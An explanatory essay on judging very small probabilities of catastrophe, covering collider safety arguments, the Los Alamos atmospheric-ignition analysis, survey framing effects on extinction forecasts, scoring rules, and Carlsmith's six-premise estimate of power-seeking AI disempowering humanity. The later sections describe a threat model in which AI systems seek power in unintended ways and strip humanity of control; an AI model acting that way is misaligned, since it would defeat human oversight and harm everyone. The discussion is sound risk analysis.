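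The Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions at energies similar to those at RHIC, which suggests that the collider is safe. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a weakness in this argument. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving at nearly the speed of light and would probably break apart when it hit another nucleus. RHIC's two beams would meet head-on and might leave a strangelet almost at rest, which could survive.

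They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas from which stars form and later destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers would have noticed if such explosions had increased the supernova rate by 50%. This limits the chance of making a dangerous strangelet to less than 1 in 10^19 per collision. RHIC would produce about 20 billion collisions a year, so the upper bound is 2 in a billion per year.

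Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent, which is 1.5 million times the bound. The possibility of an error would then add more than the bound to the total chance of catastrophe, unless the chance of catastrophe given an error were below about 7 in 10 million.

Adrian Kent found a specific way the argument could fail, described in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). A strangelet made in space must last until a star forms around it, while one made at RHIC need only last long enough to reach ordinary matter. If strangelets typically lasted more than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, RHIC could make dangerous ones, and almost none of those made in space would survive to affect a star. Kent also questioned the assumption in Brookhaven's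 own safety report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, that the iron nuclei common in cosmic rays are nearly equivalent to gold.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) showed that both groups also misread their own results. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But if the risk were at their bound of 2 in a billion per year, one dangerous strangelet would be expected in that time, and the Earth would probably be destroyed. The first version of the Brookhaven report gave several bounds on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years, based on different assumptions, and said that even a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

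Kent multiplied the risks by the number of people who would die. The bound from Dar and colleagues is 2 in 100 million over ten years, which allows up to 120 expected deaths in a population of 6 billion. He thought it clear that no government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula, who led the panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd". Kent noted that the figures were upper bounds, and that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. After his criticism, the Brookhaven authors withdrew their reassuring descriptions of the bounds and relied on the theoretical arguments. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiment partly because of the first version of their paper.

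Kent's paper itself overstated Brookhaven's weakest bound by a factor of two, an error he corrected only in 2015. The error did not affect his argument, which shows that P(not A) depends on what counts as a flaw. If any mistake counts, nearly every long argument is flawed, but P(X|not A) is tiny because most mistakes are harmless. If only mistakes that remove the grounds for reassurance count, flaws are much rarer, but P(X|not A) is higher. The 11 percent rate of faulty statistical results covers mistakes of all kinds, so combining it with a value of P(X|not A) that fits only serious mistakes would exaggerate the danger.

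The errors in the collider reports fell between these extremes. The Moon argument had a real gap, and the reports also neglected observation selection effects, an error that Tegmark and Bostrom corrected after RHIC had been running for five years. In both cases the people who found the problem also found another argument for a low bound. That is some evidence that P(X|not A) was small, although a few repairs can't show that it was as low as one in a million.

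### Several arguments in place of one

By 2008, CERN was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and public concern had moved to microscopic black holes. Physicists had generally assumed that any black hole the machine made would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking's theory predicts. But two of them had proposed using colliders to test Hawking's prediction, and critics asked whether the safety case could assume the prediction was correct.

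Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, built a case that did not depend on it. Ord and colleagues describe the paper as three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it are wrong:

- Several different physical theories all predict that the black holes would evaporate quickly.
- If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge. The Earth would then have stopped the charged black holes that cosmic rays produce, and it would already have shown the effects.
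- If they were both stable and neutral, cosmic rays would also have made them in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to capture them. Any black hole able to consume the Earth before its natural end would have consumed those stars far sooner, and astronomers can see that they have survived.

Suppose each of three arguments has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three share a fatal mistake, such as a wrong belief about how gravity behaves at very small distances, the chance that they all fail is slightly more than 1 in 1,000. Adding a fourth argument with the same weakness would barely lower that chance. Kent gave a similar warning about RHIC: the bounds from cosmic rays rely on some theoretical assumptions, so a mistake in the theory could undermine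 both the theoretical case and the evidence meant to support it.

Independence also depends on who checks the work. People who want an experiment to go ahead may all overlook the same problem. Ord and colleagues recommend that other groups repeat the calculations, and that a separate team try to show that the danger is real. Something similar happened in August 2008, when the physicist Rainer Plaga published a paper arguing that black holes at colliders might still be dangerous. *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008) responded the same month.

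### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Physicists at Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, faced a similar question in the 1940s. They wondered whether the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the analysis in 1946, the year after the first test. According to their summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the air would always lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it.

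Where Konopinski and colleagues lacked measurements, they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched. In their calculations the air still lost more energy than it gained, although the margin shrank at higher temperatures. Such assumptions protect against errors in known quantities, but not against overlooking a reaction, which was the mistake at Castle Bravo eight years later. Konopinski and colleagues did look for other reactions, including those of hydrogen in steam from the oceans. But they conceded a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and called for further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In effect, they acknowledged P(not A) without estimating it.

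Later work reduced the doubt. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the wartime bomb project. According to Buck, Compton had resolved during the war not to go ahead with the project if the chance of destroying the world was greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could find no way to derive such a figure from the 1946 analysis. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Kent still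 thinks Compton probably gave Buck the figure, because he seems never to have corrected her account.

The formula could produce a figure of this size. If the analysis had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the chance of ignition in that case was 3 in 1,000, the result would be three in a million. Nothing suggests that Compton reasoned this way. But if he had, Bethe could not have refuted him just by replying that no bomb could create the conditions for ignition, because that reply depends on the analysis being correct.

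### What to believe if the argument fails

The weakest part of the method is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues agree that nobody knows what value to give it, so for the LHC they worked out how low it would have to be to keep expected deaths within a limit of 1,000. With 6.5 billion people alive, the possibility of a flawed argument can add at most 1.5 in 10 million to the probability of catastrophe. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) must be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

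Whether 0.15 percent is bold depends on what someone would think about the LHC without the safety report. Alexander (2010) illustrates this dependence in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* with an imaginary election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If the model is broken, a person who knows nothing else about the election goes back to even odds. In general, a flawed argument leaves people with the credence they would have had without it. An argument that is 99 percent likely to be sound can therefore lower a person's probability by at most a factor of 100, however small the number it produces.

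Alexander wrote partly in response to people who put the chance of an LHC disaster as low as 1 in 10^25 based on the cosmic ray argument. He noted that the simple version of that argument was incomplete, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to pass through the Earth. His most extreme example is a creationist calculation that gives a living cell a 1 in 10^4,478,296 chance of forming. The arithmetic may well be right, but the calculation assumes that all the parts came together at random in one step.

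Returning to the prior when an argument proves flawed is only an approximation, because the right estimate depends on the kind of flaw. An arithmetic error is not evidence about black holes, so it leaves a person's earlier view in place. Finding that a theory is mistaken could raise or lower the estimated risk. The theories that led physicists to think the LHC might make black holes also predict that the black holes would evaporate, and if those theories are wrong, there is less reason to expect black holes in the first place.

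Ord and colleagues argue that an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, but too low by much more. The possibility of a flaw can therefore raise the average even if the flaw is as likely to have made the estimate too high as too low. For example, if the correct figure is equally likely to be zero or one in a million, the average is one in two million, which is 500 times the original estimate.

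Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so the world is just as likely to end because someone didn't drop it, and the two risks cancel. This seems right for pencils. For a collider, the question becomes whether a strangelet or a stable black hole is plausible enough to make running it riskier than not running it. The physicists who reviewed collider safety thought that neither was.

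Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion. The remaining 10 percent chance that the right estimate is one in a million still brings the overall probability to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

People can sometimes know very small probabilities, as in a lottery. In a draw with a billion tickets, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and doubt about how the lottery works need not raise it. As Alexander explains, someone may have fixed the draw, but there is no more reason to think they fixed it for Bob than for anyone else. Bob's chance is that low before anyone makes an argument, because exactly one of a billion candidates has to win. The low figure for RHIC had to come from an argument about strangelets,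 so it is only as reliable as that argument.

People also disagree about how often such arguments fail. In the discussion under his essay *I've got to admit I disagree with a lot of Advancing Certainty*, Alexander considered the view that Kelvin's mistake is weak evidence about modern physicists, because they know about it and won't repeat it. He replied that modern physicists should be grouped with earlier scientists who also knew their predecessors' mistakes and planned to avoid them, and that not all of those scientists succeeded. The critic who answered him thought that people too often reject a very low probability out of a general worry about overconfidence, without finding anything wrong with it.

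Two people can agree about how reliable an argument is and still reach very different estimates. Suppose both read a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and both think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed. Without the report, one would have estimated the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and the other at one in a billion. After reading it, the first person's estimate is about one in a million and the second's is still one in a billion. Their estimates now differ by a factor of a thousand instead of a million, and a more precise calculation by the same method would not bring them closer.

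## How people judge, state and score very small probabilities

People have to turn records and arguments into a probability, and the way they are asked for it can change their answer by almost six orders of magnitude. The clearest example comes from surveys that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In the tournament, specialists and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) spent four months discussing threats to humanity, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025). The specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6 percent, and the superforecasters' was 1 percent.

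The institute put the same question to 912 college graduates, whom it recruited through an online platform. Their median answer was 5 percent. The institute then asked people from the same sample again, but first showed them ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States. This time they answered by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

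| Median answer | Asked for a percentage | Shown examples and asked for 1 in X | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction by 2100 caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With eight billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of extinction comes to 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance comes to about 530.

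### What could have caused the drop

Unlike in the first survey, respondents in the second saw examples, answered in odds instead of percentages, and had already thought about the question once. The survey can't show how much each change contributed. Separating their effects would require different groups, some answering in percentages after seeing the examples and others answering in odds without them.

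The percentage format could have raised the original answers. The smallest whole percentage above zero is 1, so someone who means only "very unlikely" may well write 1 or 2. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, suspects that people who state a low number often don't know the difference between 2 percent and 1 in 300,000. He said this while discussing the surveys in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He gave the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked in an interview for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, and then suggested about 15 percent.

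The same probability can seem larger or smaller depending on how it is written. In three experiments, Denes-Raj and colleagues found that people judge an unlikely event less likely when its chance is given as 1 in 20 than as 10 in 200. That effect alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 750,000.

The examples could also have worked as anchors, pulling people's answers towards them. The median answer was close to one of the examples, 1 in 10 million. When the institute later removed the lowest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest one that remained. Karger thought they might have misjudged the risk badly, or might only have wanted to say that it was very low. If they only wanted to say it was very low, the number they gave depended on which examples were listed.

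A handful of extreme answers can't explain the drop, because the institute reported medians, so at least half of its respondents must have answered 1 in 15 million or lower. Extreme answers do explain some other findings about small probabilities. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed experiments in which people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probability of every pathway to it, and found that a small group who gave extremely low answers had produced much of the effect.

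By September 2024, the institute had not tried the second method on experts or superforecasters. Both groups would probably change their answers less, because many experts already had a figure in mind and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. But even if the experts' median fell by three orders of magnitude instead of almost six, it would drop from 6 percent to about 1 in 17,000.

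### When people overweight small chances and when they ignore them

Psychologists have found that people sometimes give small probabilities too much weight and sometimes too little. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people either a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds or 5 pounds for certain. The average payoff is the same, but 72 percent chose the gamble. When the same amounts were losses, 83 percent chose to lose 5 pounds for certain rather than risk losing 5,000. In both cases most people acted as if the small chance were larger than it was, which helps to explain why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

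Kahneman and Tversky later fitted a curve to choices like these. For losses, it gives a 1 percent chance a weight of about 4 percent. Extended to a chance of one in a million, it would give a weight of about 1 in 14,000, but their gambles did not go below 1 percent. They had already warned in their 1979 paper that the pattern breaks down for very unlikely events, which people either ignore or exaggerate. These experiments also measured choices rather than beliefs, since the experimenters had told participants that the chance was 1 in 1,000.

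Strong feelings make people less sensitive to probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20. The median was $1 when the chance was 1 percent and $18 when it was 99 percent. For the same chances of a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. If people react to extinction in the same way, they may respond mainly to the fact that it is possible rather than to how likely it is.

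Both experiments used chances far higher than those in many disputes about catastrophe. *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), by Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Kahneman, tested a more relevant range. Different groups read about a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal accident, and rated its danger about the same. People could distinguish such risks only when they had fairly detailed descriptions of other risks for comparison. This lends some support to giving survey respondents examples, although a person who ranks several risks correctly can still overestimate all of them a thousandfold.

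People are more likely to ignore a small chance when they learn about it from experience than when they read a description of it. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed this in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). One choice was between losing 3 for certain and taking a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Among people who read the odds, 64 percent chose the certain loss. Among those who had to learn the odds by pressing two buttons and seeing the results, only 28 percent did. They typically pressed the buttons about 15 times. Someone who uses about half of those presses, seven, on the risky button has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the large loss.

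People tend to give a small chance too much weight when someone describes it to them, especially if it is frightening, and too little when they have lived with it and nothing has happened. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes a similar problem for forecasting. People usually treat a very small probability as zero, but greatly overestimate it once someone asks them to think about it. This suggests that survey answers will be too high, because a survey has to ask. But asking can also produce extremely low answers, such as the median of 1 in 15 million.

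### Why feedback does not correct the error

Forecasters normally improve by comparing their forecasts with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a lower score is better. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

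| Forecast | Brier score if the event does not happen | Brier score if it happens | Logarithmic score if the event does not happen | Logarithmic score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 0.001% | 0.0000000001 | 0.99998 | 0.00001 | 11.5 |

The two forecasts' Brier scores differ by about one millionth if the event doesn't happen, and by only 0.002 if it does. Moving a forecast from 70 to 71 percent for an event that happens improves the score by 0.0059, about 6,000 times the one-millionth difference. A forecaster who wants a good Brier score should therefore spend her time on ordinary questions.

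Both scores are "proper", meaning that people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. But the incentive to do so can be tiny. Suppose a tournament deducts $1,000 for each point of a forecaster's score, and she believes the chance is 0.001 percent but writes 0.1 percent by mistake. By her own estimate, the mistake costs her on average a tenth of a cent under the Brier score and about 94 cents under the logarithmic score.

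The drawback of the logarithmic score is that a single event can decide the ranking. Someone who always says 0.001 percent gains about 0.001 on a colleague who says 0.1 percent each time nothing happens, but loses 4.6 if one of the events occurs, which cancels the gain from about 4,650 questions. A forecaster who said zero would receive an infinitely bad score if the event occurred.

No scoring rule can make up for a shortage of events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a set of unrelated events a 0.1 percent chance, another gives each a 0.001 percent chance, and we initially consider the two equally likely to be right. If none of the events happens, we need about 3,000 events before the odds are 20 to 1 that the second forecaster is right. If the forecasts are 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100 million, we need about 3 million.

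The public's two answers are so far apart that testing them would take many fewer questions. Suppose the same people were asked about 59 unrelated events, and for each one they answered 5 percent or 1 in 15 million, depending on how the question was asked. If none of the events happened, that would favour the lower figures by slightly more than 20 to 1. This would show which way of asking exaggerates more, though it would not tell us the chance of extinction.

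*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) says that this field has "slow accuracy feedback". For questions about the distant future, the tournament therefore also asked people to predict what superforecasters and experts would say, and rewarded them for being close. Karger and his colleagues had tested this idea on 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions whose answers they could check. One third got no reward for accuracy, one third were rewarded for matching what happened, and one third for matching superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups with rewards did about equally well, and both did better than the group without. But if superforecasters exaggerate small chances, this method rewards everyone else for exaggerating them too.

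### Better ways to ask

Researchers can test ways of asking about small probabilities by using rare events whose frequency they know. Karger demonstrated this in his interview by asking Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. He told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the right answer was around 1 in 50,000. The example raised her estimate and made it more accurate, whereas the examples in the public survey came with a steep fall in estimates. Karger acknowledged that one person's success doesn't show that examples help on average.

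Karger also described an experiment on this question, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov. After the team had collected forecasts from a few hundred people, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers about unlikely events than others, but Karger did not know whether the result would last. A method that works for events with known frequencies may also not work for extinction. Karger suggested working up to extinction through questions such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now, where past frequencies are still useful but less reliable.

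Morris also lists the institute's plans to check whether skilled forecasters contradict themselves when they judge very small probabilities, and to have them forecast events in simulated worlds, where the researchers can know the true chance. The institute was also considering asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a lightning strike, instead of asking for a number. In the comments on the post, Stan Pinsent proposed asking for the order of magnitude first and then narrowing the range. He also proposed showing people what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives 1 percent for extinction from biological causes and 0.8 percent for extinction from natural pandemics is implying that natural pandemics account for 80 percent of the biological risk, and may want to reconsider.

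Some of the exaggeration may arise because people imagine a less severe event than the one they are asked about. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, which means the deaths of about 99.99994 percent of a population of eight billion. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, guessed that many forecasters had instead estimated the chance of losing 99 to 99.99 percent. A loss of 99.99 percent would leave 800,000 survivors. He recommended asking about several intermediate levels of loss.

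The tournament's results will not settle much of this soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that most of the tournament's forecasts of existential risk for 2030 were very low. If no such catastrophe happens by then, those forecasts will all receive nearly the same Brier score.

### Whether to state a number at all

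Some critics conclude that people should not use such numbers in public decisions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this about AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They say a credible forecast needs either a suitable reference class or a well-tested theory, such as the physics that predicts an asteroid's path. They argue that forecasters have neither for extinction caused by AI and must rely on personal judgement. They also argue that success on ordinary forecasts is little evidence of skill at estimating tail risks, because overestimating these risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. They think governments should look for policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

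The arithmetic of scoring supports them on the second point, and the surveys show how much unreliable numbers could affect decisions. Suppose a government values each life at $1 million and could spend $1 billion to remove a risk of extinction. With eight billion lives at stake, the spending is worthwhile if the risk is above 1 in 8 million, so it is easily justified at 5 percent but not at 1 in 15 million.

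However, the government must still decide whether to spend the money. If it applies the same test without naming a probability, it acts as if the risk were above or below 1 in 8 million. Karger makes a similar argument about policy debates, which usually assume that a risk is large enough to matter without saying how large. If a figure is stated, people can at least say whether it is too high or too low, and why. Karger would account for the doubtful methods by widening the range of probabilities in any analysis that uses them.

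Leaving out the number can also do harm. In 1961, American military planners gave the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs a "fair chance" of success. David Gray, the general who chose the phrase, later said he had meant odds of about 3 to 1 against. Mellers and colleagues report that he believed his vague wording had contributed to the blunder. The Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass atrocities, defends asking experts for numbers by citing a four-year experiment in geopolitical forecasting. When researchers rounded more than 760,000 forecasts from the experiment to coarser categories, the forecasts became less accurate. This is good evidence that forecasters can distinguish 60 percent from 70 percent, but it doesn't show that anyone can distinguish 0.1 percent from 0.001 percent.

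Another proposal is to ask for other numbers as well as a probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "Belief" in a star is 1/6. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides are like those you have seen, the probability is 1/3. Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, Plausibility is one minus the evidence against it, and the gap between them measures ignorance.

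The same probability can therefore reflect very different amounts of evidence. Lohn calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the Belief in catastrophe by the total Belief for and against it. An expert with a Belief of 0.25 in catastrophe, 0.75 in no catastrophe and no ignorance gives a probability of 25 percent. An expert with 0.001 for catastrophe, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance also gives 25 percent. *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability* (2024) similarly notes that, in air pollution forecasts, equal confidence in two outcomes may come from many simulations or from having no relevant experience, and a probability alone doesn't show which.

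Lohn applies this to a study in which people concerned about AI gave a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and sceptics gave 0.1 percent. Both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics put the evidence against it at 0.4995 and the concerned group put it at only 0.0015. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. Lohn doubts that this describes the real groups, who seemed from their arguments to disagree about the evidence for catastrophe too.

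In that example, the concerned group's 25 percent comes from the ratio of two tiny numbers, with 99.8 percent assigned to ignorance. The formula divides that 99.8 percent in the same proportion as the evidence. Dividing it equally, following the principle of indifference, would give about 50 percent.

Combining estimates from several experts also requires choosing how to interpret the confidence they did not assign to catastrophe. Suppose two independent experts report 15 percent and 20 percent confidence in catastrophe. If the remaining 85 and 80 percent represent ignorance, the experts' combined Belief in catastrophe is 0.32. If they represent evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule gives 0.042 and another gives 0.03. An analyst who chooses an interpretation without asking the experts which they meant could therefore change the result by a factor of ten.

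Lohn accepts that different rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify something unknowable. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. The answers could show where two people disagree. But someone who can't tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million will probably also struggle to say whether their Belief is 0.0005 or 0.000005.

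## How breaking a risk into steps changes the total

Because very small probabilities are so hard to judge directly, analysts often divide an unlikely event into steps that must all happen, estimate each step and multiply. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The last two terms are conditional probabilities, which assume that the earlier steps have happened. If these probabilities are right, the product is right too, no matter how many steps there are or how closely they are related.

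Small changes in the steps can produce a large change in their product. Six steps at 40 percent each give a total of 0.4 percent, while six at 80 percent give 26 percent. Two people who differ by only a factor of two on each step can therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of 64.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied this method to the chance that people permanently lose control of advanced AI by 2070. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and would have a reasonably accurate picture of what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier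 ones were true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65 percent.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80 percent.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use: 40 percent.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65 percent.
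5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 percent.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith thought he should perhaps add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10 percent, but his note gave no new figures for the premises.

He warned readers not to rely on the exact number. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his own best guess varied from 1 to 10 percent depending on his mood. Adding just ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the total to 12 percent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8 percent.

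Open Philanthropy also asked other people to review the report and give their own probabilities. The totals in the twelve public reviews range from 0.00002 percent, or 1 in 5 million, to more than 77 percent. Half are at 2 percent or below. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters to assess the same premises. They answered alone, discussed their answers and then updated them. The table shows their final medians and some of the invited reviewers' answers, all in percent.

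| | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to make safe | 4. $1 trillion of damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
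| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

In some cases the steps show where a disagreement lies. Carlsmith's total is about 230,000 times that of Thorstad, a philosopher. Carlsmith's answers to premises 3 and 5 are higher by factors of 400 and 80, which together account for a factor of 32,000, so the two could concentrate on those premises. Lifland and Garfinkel would find it harder to know where to start, because their answers to each premise differ by at most a factor of five. Lifland's total is still 75 times Garfinkel's because his answer is higher on every premise.

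The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42 percent, and Carlsmith's multiply to 21 percent. For the last three premises, theirs multiply to 0.5 percent and his to 25 percent. So compared with Carlsmith, the superforecasters thought dangerous systems were more likely to be built but far less likely to cause a catastrophe. Part of this gap has little to do with forecasting, because premise 6, that a permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, is partly an ethical claim. Replacing the superforecasters' probability for that premise with Carlsmith's 95 percent would more than double the product of their estimates.

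The forecasters' median answers to the six premises multiply to only 0.2 percent, although their median total was 1 percent. The two figures can differ without anyone having made a mistake, because the median answer to each premise may come from a different person.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that people who multiply steps tend to get totals that are much too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his three reasons:

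- People estimate the later steps without supposing that the earlier ones have happened, or they suppose it but don't change their other beliefs enough.
- They leave out other routes to the same outcome.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can push any total towards zero.

Yudkowsky's main example was "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an article in which the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the late stages by his original view of Trump. But if Trump had got through the early stages, that view would probably have been wrong, and his chances in the later stages would have been better than Silver had thought.

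Suppose a catastrophe needs six steps, and each is more likely if governments and companies handle a new technology badly. Each step has a 20 percent chance if they handle it well and an 80 percent chance if they handle it badly, and we think the two are equally likely. Before anything has happened, each step has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the six chances gives 1.6 percent. But once the first step has happened, bad handling is four times as likely as good handling, so the second step has a 68 percent chance. The correct probability for each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened, which gives 50, 68, 76, 79, 80 and 80 percent. Their product is 13 percent, more than eight times the first answer.

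The reviews of Carlsmith's report show a similar effect. Nine of the invited reviewers gave a probability for each of the six premises. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6 percent. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers and then averaging the nine results gives 11 percent. The second figure is higher because reviewers who gave a high answer to one premise tended to give high answers to others. Someone who trusts the nine equally should use the second figure, because if the early premises turned out to be true, that would be a reason to give the pessimists' answers more weight on the later ones.

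In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, applied the objection to Carlsmith's report. He argued that people who want to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50 percent. Six such steps give 1.6 percent and three give 12.5 percent. Carlsmith had reached 5 percent with both his six premises and a shorter three-premise version, and Soares noted that this falls between 1.6 and 12.5 percent. Soares's own answers to the three-premise version were 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. When he quickly filled in all six premises, he got 69 percent, and he took the gap as a sign that he had made the same mistake.

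Carlsmith had also restated his argument as a forecast of survival, which he put at 95 percent. Soares was not reassured, because in that version humanity survives if any one of the six steps fails. Giving each step 50 percent would then put the chance of survival at 98 percent. Soares suggested listing what survival requires instead. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. If these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. His reply is fair, but the example shows that an outcome tends to look unlikely when someone lists many requirements for it, whether the outcome is catastrophe or survival.

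### Whether a direct guess is better

Carlsmith had already warned in his report of the three problems Yudkowsky describes. He also pointed out that a direct guess can hide how many things have to happen. Someone who just says "30 percent" is still making assumptions about whether companies will build dangerous systems and whether anyone will stop them, but others can't see or question those assumptions.

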